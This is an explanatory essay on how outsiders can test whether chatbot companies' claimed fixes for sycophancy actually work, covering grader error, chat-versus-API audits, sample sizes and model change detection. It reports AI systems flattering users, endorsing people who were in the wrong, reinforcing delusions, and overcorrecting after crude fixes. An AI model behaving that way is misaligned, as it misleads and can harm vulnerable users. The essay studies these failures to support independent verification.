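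The models followed the user's bare opinion more often than a friend's, but they followed credible outside sources far more often than either. The higher a source's stated accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%), the more often the models adopted its answer. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually went with the more trustworthy source. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models yield on facts largely because they give claims in the conversation too much weight, and less because they seek the user's approval. The private-grader result doesn't rule out approval-seeking as a cause, however, because training on users' ratings could have created a habit that persists even when no user will see the answer.

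A later version of the test was meant to show whether models that resist wrong suggestions also reject correct ones. It added questions that the models had first got wrong, each with a suggestion of the right answer, so that half of all suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same kind of suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%.

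These rates combine true and false suggestions, so they don't measure sycophancy and good sense separately. They still imply that Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the true suggestions from a trustworthy source, even if it rejected every false one. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the true suggestions and at least 96% of the false ones. Shapira and colleagues would not count every accepted false suggestion as a failure, since a model can only judge a claim by the support it appears to have, and textbooks are sometimes wrong. Opus 5 would score much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but a user trying to correct a model with a reference book might prefer Sonnet 5.

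Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its answers, in which case anyone's suggestion would sway it less. The mitigation results avoid this problem because they compare each model with itself. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. For two small open models, they also tried shifting the models' internal activations away from sycophancy. The models then adopted fewer suggestions from users and also fewer from trustworthy sources. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

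The researchers also looked for a cause inside the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 weights, roughly one in ten million, that contributed strongly to sycophantic answers and little to ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wordings, and the models' reading, recall and coding stayed close to their previous level. But the models also accepted fewer true corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even though the examples used to choose the weights included none of these sources. When the researchers chose the weights again using only examples of deference to outside sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh samples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all, so a better fix might reduce one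 and spare the other, though nobody has yet shown one.

All of this concerns multiple-choice questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or social sycophancy. Crude fixes can also overcorrect these behaviours. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to validate or hedge less, the models stopped doing so entirely, even where it was appropriate. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had overcorrected in a similar way.

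A fix for sycophancy must also be tested for stubbornness. For factual questions, testers should give the old and new versions of the model two sets of prompts, one in which the user makes false claims without evidence and one in which the user offers true corrections from a good source. Suppose the model gave in to 40% of the false claims before the fix and 15% after it. If it accepted 90% of the true corrections both times, its judgement has improved. If its acceptance of true corrections fell from 90% to 50%, the fix has mostly made it less willing to change its answers. For personal advice, testers should include cases where the user did nothing wrong and count how often the model blames them.

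### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Most tests of open-ended responses rely on a grader model, and graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic responses that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. The rate a test reports is a blend of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

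Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical example, a grader flags 15% of responses before a fix and 5% after it, an apparent fall of 67%. Its specificity is 0.99, so it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. If its sensitivity is 0.9 both before and after the fix, the true prevalence of unacceptable responses fell from 15.7% (0.14/0.89) to 4.5% (0.04/0.89). The true fall is therefore about 71%, slightly larger than the apparent one.

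Now suppose that the fix removed obvious compliments and left subtler flattery, which the grader catches only 40% of the time. With the same observed rates, prevalence after the fix is 0.04/0.39, or 10.3%, and the true fall is only about 35%. Poor sensitivity distorts a before-and-after comparison very little if it is equally poor both times, because the error cancels out of the ratio. A change in sensitivity can make the comparison misleading, and a company can cause one unintentionally by training against the grader's verdicts.

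An outsider can look for such a change by reading responses that the grader passed. In this example, about 0.5% of the passed responses after the fix would be sycophantic if sensitivity stayed at 0.9, and about 6.5% would be if it fell to 0.4. In a random sample of 300 passed responses, a careful reader would expect to find one or two sycophantic ones if sensitivity was still 0.9 and about 19 if it was 0.4.

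Published checks on graders seldom go this far. Fanous and colleagues compared SycEval's grader with only 20 human labels per dataset. ELEPHANT's grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time, on 150 examples for each behaviour. That overall agreement is respectable, but the correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately for each version of the model. If both were 0.83 for GPT-4o and GPT-5 alike, true differences between the models would be about one and a half times as large as those in the table, and the 7-point rise in accepted framing among people at fault would be nearly 11 points. If GPT-5's style made its responses harder to grade, the measured differences could be too large or too small. When Klem and Peters applied ELEPHANT to four newer models, they took the useful precaution of having two annotators check a sample from all four without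 knowing which model wrote each response.

The human labels can also be disputed. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, a single expert's ratings of what counts as sycophantic had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a panel of three would reach about 0.40 and a panel of ten about 0.69. ELEPHANT's annotators agreed much more, but they worked from written definitions and had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. Written definitions make labels consistent, but readers still have to judge whether the definitions are right.

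### The heart drugs that improved the wrong number

Even a perfectly graded test may measure something other than what people care about. Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which they measure in place of the outcome that matters because they are quicker or cheaper to obtain. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The best-known cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

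A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills. Doctors reasonably expected that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The US regulator approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985, and the CAST trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden death.

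The trial enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 received flecainide or the similar drug encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that these deaths occurred even though the drugs successfully suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate measure. It adds that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths in the treated group.

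Extra beats did signal danger, but it was a mistake to infer that suppressing them would remove the danger, because the drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm in other ways. Even careful counting of heartbeats would not have revealed this. The investigators had to compare deaths among treated and untreated patients.

### Does less sycophantic text mean less harm?

A sycophancy score is a surrogate too, because it measures text and we care about how the text affects people. A fix could lower the score without helping anyone, or even do harm, for instance if a curt reply drove a distressed person away from the only place they had asked for help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overcorrection, because some people turn to a chatbot for reassurance knowing it won't judge them, and blunt, confident advice can be wrong.

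The best evidence that sycophantic answers do harm comes from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomly assigned participants to a model that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from r/AmITheAsshole where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read one reply from the model. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with the model over eight rounds of live chat. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average difference the sycophantic model made.

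| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that judges a fix by ratings or return visits could easily mistake the harmful version for the better one.

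Tone made no significant difference to either outcome in the table. Warm, informal endorsements and flat, machine-like ones moved people's judgement about equally, and telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them. This is probably the most useful result for choosing a measure, because a company could remove the exclamation marks and compliments and lower its score on a test of overt praise without reducing these effects, if the model still endorsed what the user had done.

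The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. So they can't show how much it helps to move a model from strong endorsement to mild endorsement. They recorded participants' intentions after one session and did not follow up to see who apologised. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some of the participants who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

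Findings about quarrels also don't automatically apply to delusions or suicidal thoughts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made a similar mistake with CAST when they applied its results to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. Even within ordinary use, different behaviours may do different kinds of harm. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and others in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme.

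Ideally, an outsider would test a fix as CAST tested its drugs, by randomly assigning people to the old and new versions and measuring what happens to them, but the trial would have to be large. Suppose a fix turned endorsement into disapproval in a quarter of conversations like those in the live-chat experiment. The average gain in willingness to repair would be about a quarter of 0.49, or 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. Given the spread of answers in that experiment, a trial would need nearly 8,000 people, roughly ten times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

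Most outsiders will therefore have to measure a surrogate, and some surrogates have better evidence than others. Experiments have linked the share of responses that endorse the user's conduct when the user is in the wrong to what people believe and intend afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed the poster's conduct in an average of 51% of cases on Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. There is no comparable evidence for a count of compliments.

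## Testing the public product before and after a fix

An outsider who has chosen a measure can check a claimed fix without the company's help by using the product as customers do, giving the old and new versions the same prompts, and comparing the answers. Getting access to the old version is the hard part. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for about four days in April 2025, and anyone who started writing a test when OpenAI began the rollback had about a day to finish it.

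Testing has to begin before the fix is released. A researcher might give ChatGPT the same few hundred prompts every week and, when OpenAI announces a change, compare the results from the weeks before and after it. Occasionally a company keeps the old version available alongside the new one, as OpenAI did for paying users after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. This allows a better comparison, because outsiders can test both versions on the same day.

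### How to run the test

The prompts should be ones the company has not seen, since a company can train a model on any test it knows about, even by accident. The outsider should also set the scoring rules in advance. To prove later that neither the prompts nor the rules changed, the outsider can publish a cryptographic hash of them before testing, a short string that changes if anyone alters a word. The three outside audits described below all drew their prompts from public benchmarks, so the companies could have seen them. There is no sign that any company trained on those prompts, but nobody outside can rule it out.

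Test prompts also stop being secret after the first round, because every prompt typed into ChatGPT reaches OpenAI's servers. A reasonable compromise is to repeat half the prompts in each round and draw the other half fresh from the same pool. If the new version improves far more on the repeated half, the test has probably leaked.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful published procedure for handling accounts in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They opened new accounts, used one subscription type per company, turned off memory, and started a new chat for every prompt. They ran each prompt five times and rotated the runs among several accounts so that one odd account could not skew the results. They sent each prompt to the API and the chat interface within seconds of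 each other, in case the company updated something in between. One interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software entered the text another way. They also counted a refusal as an answer and did not retry it. This is essential when testing a fix for conversations about self-harm, because a refusal may be what the company changed.

Each prompt needs several runs because a chatbot's answers vary. When Klem and Peters put the same prompts to four chat interfaces three times each, their grader model gave all three answers the same score in only 76% of cases. A tester who collected one answer before a fix and one after would see many scores rise or fall by chance. The test also needs many different prompts, because a tester who collects fifty answers to one question about a quarrel with a flatmate learns little about how the chatbot answers other questions.

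Some of the prompts should open long conversations, where reusing the same prompts before and after the fix no longer works well. From the second turn on, what a user would naturally write depends on what the chatbot has just said. A fixed script keeps the user's messages identical but soon stops making sense as a conversation. Having another language model play the user sounds more natural but gives each version a different conversation. The simulated user is usually the better choice, because the fix was meant partly to change how the chatbot steers a conversation. The outsider then has to keep the simulator constant too, which is easiest with an open model because no one can withdraw or update a downloaded copy.

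Grading should wait until both rounds are complete. The outsider can then remove the labels, shuffle the old and new answers, and have people or a grader model score them together. Graders who know which version is supposedly fixed may see the improvement they expect, and graders who score one batch in March and another in June may change their standards in between. Blinding won't be perfect, because regular users can often recognise a model by its style. It helps to ask the graders to guess which version produced each answer and to report how often they were right.

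### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat interface

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, follows much of this design. The researchers took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a public test of whether models reinforce delusions. One message comes from a user who believes that overheard remarks are answering their thoughts, and another from a user who suspects that a research station is causing freak weather. The researchers tested each message on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations. Kimi K2, an open model, played the user for 20 turns. For the chat interface, research assistants opened new accounts, used temporary chats, and pasted every message by hand.

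Two assistants graded each conversation turn by turn. They marked every instance of four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy. They rated each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The scores below are the total strength per turn, so a score of 2 could mean two mild instances or one moderate one.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, chat | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
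|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In the chat interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as GPT-4o. Sycophancy fell by 53%, the smallest relative drop among the four negative behaviours, and GPT-5 still scored higher for sycophancy than for pushing back. Kirgis and colleagues describe its sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. That rate is an upper limit, because each instance adds at least 1 to the total. If the average instance was of moderate strength, there were about eight in a 20-turn conversation, which is still a lot when the user may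 be losing touch with reality.

A tester who had used only the API would have overstated the improvement. Negative behaviour fell by 85% there, against 69% in the chat interface. The gap is wider still for referrals to help. In the API, GPT-4o almost never made them and GPT-5 made them often, but in the chat interface the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's documentation presented both API models as the ones that ChatGPT used. (The API was an unsteady guide in another way, since an August test of GPT-5 had given the opposite result to the October one.)

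Conversation length also mattered. In the chat interface, the two models reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns and differed only in the second half of the conversation, so a three-turn test would have found little difference. Both models made a similar total number of referrals to help, but GPT-4o made most of them early, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 made more as the conversation went on, which is presumably when a user who is getting worse needs them.

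The two assistants' ratings of the replies had a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours. The correlation was 0.68 for referrals to help, which are easy to spot, and only 0.21 for sycophancy. Random disagreement matters less than these figures suggest, because each score averages 280 turns and individual errors mostly cancel out. Errors from a shared expectation would not cancel out, and the assistants could have had one because they also pasted the messages into ChatGPT and so knew which model they were grading. Some of their notes compare the two models by name. GPT-5, used as a grader, reached the same main conclusions from the transcripts, but it was grading its own replies against its predecessor's.

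The 53% is also imprecise because the audit used 14 conversations per version. If the two sets of conversations are treated as independent, the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 72%. Sycophancy very likely fell in conversations like these, but the audit cannot establish whether it fell by a quarter or by two thirds. The improvement also varied by subject, and GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual discussions.

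### Why 53% does not contradict 69%

OpenAI claimed a larger fall for GPT-5, 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Its figures and the audit's measure different things, so the audit neither shows that the company exaggerated nor confirms the claim, even though the audit's confidence interval just reaches 69%.

OpenAI's figures describe real traffic, which is mostly ordinary requests for recipes, emails or code. Kirgis and colleagues chose 14 conversations likely to go wrong and added up the strength of the praise in them. If a model went from three strong compliments in a reply to one mild one, its score on their scale would improve greatly, but a count of sycophantic responses would still include that reply. The graders, definitions and dates also differed.

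Both figures could be right for the same model. Suppose that 99% of responses are to ordinary requests, where sycophancy falls from 10% to 3%, and the other 1% are in emotionally charged conversations, where it falls from 80% to 40%. The overall rate then falls from 10.7% to 3.4%, a drop of about 69%, while the rate in charged conversations only halves. The audit is good evidence that OpenAI was right that sycophancy fell. It also shows how much sycophancy remained in the conversations where flattery is most dangerous, which OpenAI's average could not show.

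### The chat interface is usually more sycophantic

Kirgis and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models and defined sycophancy mostly as overt praise. Klem and Peters compared the API with the chat interface for four companies' products in April and May 2026, using ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy. They used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had found at fault, and 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. They sent each prompt to the chat interface three times and to the API once, with further API runs at a setting that minimises randomness, for a total of 57,000 responses. The table shows the percentage that counted as sycophantic, first for the API at its normal settings, then for the chat interface.

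| Product | Validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing | Clearing both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 96.2, 96.4 | 74.8, 92.3 | 62.8, 92.7 | 20.4, 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5, 92.7 | 33.1, 64.3 | 44.9, 59.9 | 22.1, 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4, 89.3 | 39.4, 60.6 | 63.4, 58.9 | 11.1, 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7, 89.8 | 40.3, 45.9 | 62.0, 63.1 | 82.3, 43.0 |

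The chat interface was more sycophantic in most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin. Klem and Peters express the differences as odds ratios, the largest of which is 7.56, for ChatGPT's acceptance of the user's framing. ChatGPT accepted the framing about one and a half times as often in the chat interface, at 92.7% compared with 62.8%. The odds ratio is much larger because it compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are about 12.7 to 1 at 92.7% and 1.7 to 1 at 62.8%.

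DeepSeek reversed the pattern on moral questions. It told both parties to a conflict that they were in the right 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% of the time in the chat interface. A hidden system prompt or a different version of the model seems at least as likely to explain this gap as culture. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony might favour consistent verdicts, but the same company supplies both products, so culture could explain the gap only if it had shaped one and not the other.

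The rates in the framing column are probably too high. The two blinded annotators found that the model had accepted the user's framing in 31% and 36% of the 100 responses they checked, while the grader model's figure was 53%. The differences between rates could also be wrong if the style of the chat interface affects the grader. The last column avoids this problem because the model had to give a one-word verdict, so no grader was needed.

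Wang and colleagues ran the same two-sided test on 100 conflicts in the spring of 2026, which gives a partial check on Klem and Peters's results. The share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides rose from 23% in the API to 34% in the chat interface for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 14% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode. Klem and Peters also found increases for both models. But for GPT-5.3, Wang and colleagues found no clear difference (32% and 29%), while Klem and Peters found that the rate more than doubled. That disagreement is too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which OpenAI may configure differently, but neither team compared subscriptions. Anyone testing a fix should probably include at least one free and one paid account.

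Adding a chat interface's system prompt to API requests does not reliably reproduce the interface's results. Wang and colleagues tried this with system prompts that other people had extracted and published, and the average gap between API and interface across their nine benchmarks hardly changed. Gemini's rate of clearing both sides overshot the interface's 33%, reaching 44%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 21% to 12%, further from the interface's 32%. No standard correction converts an API result into a product result, so a fix announced for the product has to be tested in the product.

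### How many responses are enough

Small tests can miss real improvements and can also find imaginary ones. Testers usually plan for a significance level of 5%, which means that they will wrongly report a change one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and a power of 80%, which means that they will detect a real change of the stated size four times in five. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p*₀ before the fix and *p*₁ after it, the number of responses needed from each version is approximately

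*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For a fall from 15% to 5%, the top of the fraction is 0.175 and the bottom is 0.01, so the test needs about 140 responses per version. One person could collect those by hand in a few days.

Now suppose a behaviour occurs in one response in 2,000, and a fix removes 65% of it, the lower end of the range OpenAI claimed in October 2025 for conversations about distress. By the same formula, the tester needs about 50,000 responses from each version, and would expect only about 25 cases before the fix and 9 after it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, collecting 50,000 responses would take six weeks, and the product might well change again before the tester finished.

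These are minimum figures, because they assume a perfect grader and unrelated responses. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 would raise the first requirement from 140 to about 650, since its mistakes would shrink the measured difference between the versions. For the rare behaviour, a grader that caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise the requirement to nearly two million responses per version. The false alarms cause most of this increase, so people would have to check every flag by hand.

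Responses from one conversation also resemble each other, so 20 turns give less information than 20 responses from separate conversations. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of turns per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. With 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, and 140 responses become about 940 turns, or 47 conversations per version. Kirgis and colleagues had 14, which was enough to detect a fall as steep as the one they found but would often be too few to detect a smaller one.

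In a widely reported test from October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* that GPT-5 gave harmful responses 63 times and GPT-4o 52 times. Futurism quoted the group's chief executive as saying that OpenAI's upgrade "generates even more potential harm". OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it had made in early October.

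If the two sets of responses were independent samples, a gap of 11 or more would occur by chance roughly 15% of the time even if the models were equally safe. But both models answered the same prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts changed category. If only 11 changed, all for the worse, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a thousand. If 61 changed, 36 for the worse and 25 for the better, chance could easily explain the gap. Both cases produce the same two totals, so a tester who uses the same prompts for both versions should publish the result for each prompt, or at least the number that changed in each direction.

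### What harder prompts gain and lose

A tester can avoid very large samples by choosing prompts that provoke the behaviour. If a set of prompts raises the starting rate from one in 2,000 to 15%, detecting a 65% fall takes about 150 responses per version instead of 50,000. Companies do this too. OpenAI, for example, did it for disallowed content after its recent models passed almost everything in the old tests.

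Testing on hard prompts does not measure how common the behaviour is overall. Overall prevalence is an average of the rates in different kinds of conversation, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and outsiders seldom know the weights. A fall from 15% to 5% on hard prompts could accompany a relative fall of 65% in real use, or a much smaller one if most of the sycophancy occurs in ordinary exchanges unlike the hard prompts. Testers can partly address this by adding ordinary prompts, perhaps from public collections of real chats. There will be too few to measure rare behaviours, but they would show whether a common fault such as flattery had decreased only in the obvious cases.

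The tester should choose the hard prompts by subject, before seeing either version's answers, to avoid the bias that may have made the new model look better than it was in OpenAI's own tests of its October update.

### Memory, long use and real people

New accounts with memory switched off allow a clean comparison, but they differ from the accounts of the people most at risk. If someone has talked to ChatGPT every night for months, its replies may draw on all those conversations. Memory is also a plausible cause of sycophancy, and OpenAI listed changes to it among the possible contributors to the April failure. A company could fix the behaviour for new accounts but not for its most attached users, without intending to deceive anyone.

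Testers could imitate real use more closely by inventing a month of conversations for one fictional person and entering it into a dozen accounts. They would use half of the accounts before the fix and the other half after it, because a reused account's memory would include the first round of testing. None of the three audits used this method. It would be slow, and a month of invented chats would still be a poor substitute for a year of real use.

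Many real conversations are also far longer than twenty turns, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. They give the example of someone who returns for several sessions in a day, each lasting a couple of hours. No published audit of the chat interface has measured whether the chatbot still suggests help late in the evening, when such a user is tired and vulnerable.

Kimi K2 played the simulated user, with instructions to be very trusting and "willingly led" into delusional thinking, and nobody had checked its behaviour against real conversations. In one exchange it kept sending messages while saying that it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with the story. A real person in that state might have stopped replying, argued, or started again in a new chat until they got the answer they wanted. A simulated user can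 show how the chatbot responds to one sort of person, but not how real people would react to its replies.

### What the terms of service allow

Even a well-designed test may break the company's rules. OpenAI's terms for education customers forbid them to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or to get around rate limits. Its business terms bar customers from using "any method to extract data" except as permitted through the APIs. On a plain reading, both bans on extraction cover a script that types prompts into ChatGPT and saves the replies, whatever its purpose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such terms may restrict browser automation even for research, and that other researchers could face legal or practical obstacles in repeating the work.

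Companies forbid automation in the chat interface because a script could copy a model's answers to train a competitor, or overload the service. This makes verification harder, because testers can automate only the API, which can give the wrong answer about whether a fix works in the chat interface. Companies enforce the rules with software that detects bots, which is partly why Klem and Peters built their collection program to save each answer as it arrived and to resume after an interruption. A detected tester might lose the accounts after completing the "before" measurements and have no way to collect the "after" ones.

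Asking for permission would remove the contractual risk, but it would also tell the company which accounts to watch. A company could instead publish a standing exemption for good-faith safety testing, with a limit on the number of queries, so that researchers would not have to identify themselves in advance. Without such an exemption, the safest course is to paste prompts by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did for 560 chat turns. That many turns is enough to check a fix for a common behaviour such as flattery, but pasting by hand is impractical for a behaviour that appears in only one response in 2,000.

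## Confirming which version was tested

A before-and-after test is useful only if the first answers came from the old version and the second from the new one. You can't confirm this from the name on the screen. "ChatGPT" is a product, not a specific model, and even a narrower name such as "GPT-5 Instant" has covered more than one model.

### Why a name is not enough

When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI described it as a system whose router chooses a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI keeps retraining the router on signals such as users switching models, so the same prompt may reach a different model a month later even if the models are unchanged. Once someone hits a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model takes over, so a tester who sends several hundred prompts in an afternoon could start on one model and finish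 on another.

Updates also reach people at different times. OpenAI announced on 3 October 2025 that its update for users in distress was "starting to roll out", but did not say when everyone would have it. A/B tests give users different versions at the same time. A conversation can also change models partway through. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 Instant or a GPT-5.4 model. In November 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*, OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra to the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT but kept the existing models in regular chat.

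Sometimes the company doesn't know what it is running. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two settings and accidentally cut it at a third, which it restored on 4 February. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. They also count three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on X.

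### The GPT-5 reversal

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, reports that GPT-5's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. They compared their own API tests from early October 2025 with the original Spiral-Bench results from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and about the reverse in October.

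A difference in the test probably didn't cause this. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the August results for their own 14 opening messages, and both rounds used the same simulated user and the same grader, GPT-5. GPT-4o served as a control, since it went through both rounds and scored about the same each time. If the simulated user or the grader had changed much, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too.

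The control is imperfect because, over 20 turns, a small change in the simulated user could send one model into a spiral but not affect another that was already heading into one. Each round also had only one conversation per opening message. These limitations might explain part of the reversal, but probably not most of it, since the ratio went from ten-to-one to one-to-ten.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. When people graded the October conversations, GPT-5 scored 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6. The ten-to-one figure comes from GPT-5's own grading, and the comparison with August relies entirely on that grading.

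The most likely cause of the reversal is the 3 October update, which OpenAI had aimed partly at psychosis and mania. Kirgis and colleagues used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, which was supposed to follow the model in ChatGPT. They present the reversal as a warning that audit results quickly go out of date. But if the update caused it, they had also unintentionally run an outside before-and-after test of OpenAI's claimed fix, and the fix passed, at least in the API.

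Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm which version was tested. OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API has no entry for gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October 2025. In 2026 OpenAI did log several switches of "chat-latest" to a newer model, but the entries give little other detail. The name's meaning also changed, from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT in June 2026 to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers in August.

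### Model Equality Testing

Outsiders can look for a change by comparing two sets of a chatbot's answers. Because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, they must check whether answers from two sources differ more than answers from a single source do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

The tester sends the same prompts to two endpoints, which are addresses that each serve a model, and collects several answers to each prompt. The two can also be one endpoint on two dates, which is the case that matters for a claimed fix. The tester then measures how similar the answers to each prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very simple measure, which lines up two answers and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). From these counts the tester computes the maximum mean discrepancy,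 or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the first endpoint, *z* and *z*′ are two from the second, *k* is the similarity of a pair, and E is the average over all pairs. The MMD is the average similarity among the first endpoint's answers, plus the average among the second's, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. Suppose that two old answers agree at 30% of positions on average, two new answers also at 30%, and an old and a new answer at 24%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

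The MMD would seldom be exactly zero, even if both collections came from the same system, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. To find out, the tester runs a permutation test by mixing the two collections, splitting the answers at random into two new groups, and computing the MMD again. The tester repeats this a thousand times and checks how often the random groups gave a value at least as large as the original one. If fewer than 5% did, the two collections probably came from different systems.

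Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed to save money or given a hidden watermark. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. (Every endpoint of Together AI passed. Liang is a co-founder of that company, which the paper discloses, along with the fact that Together saw no results before publication.)

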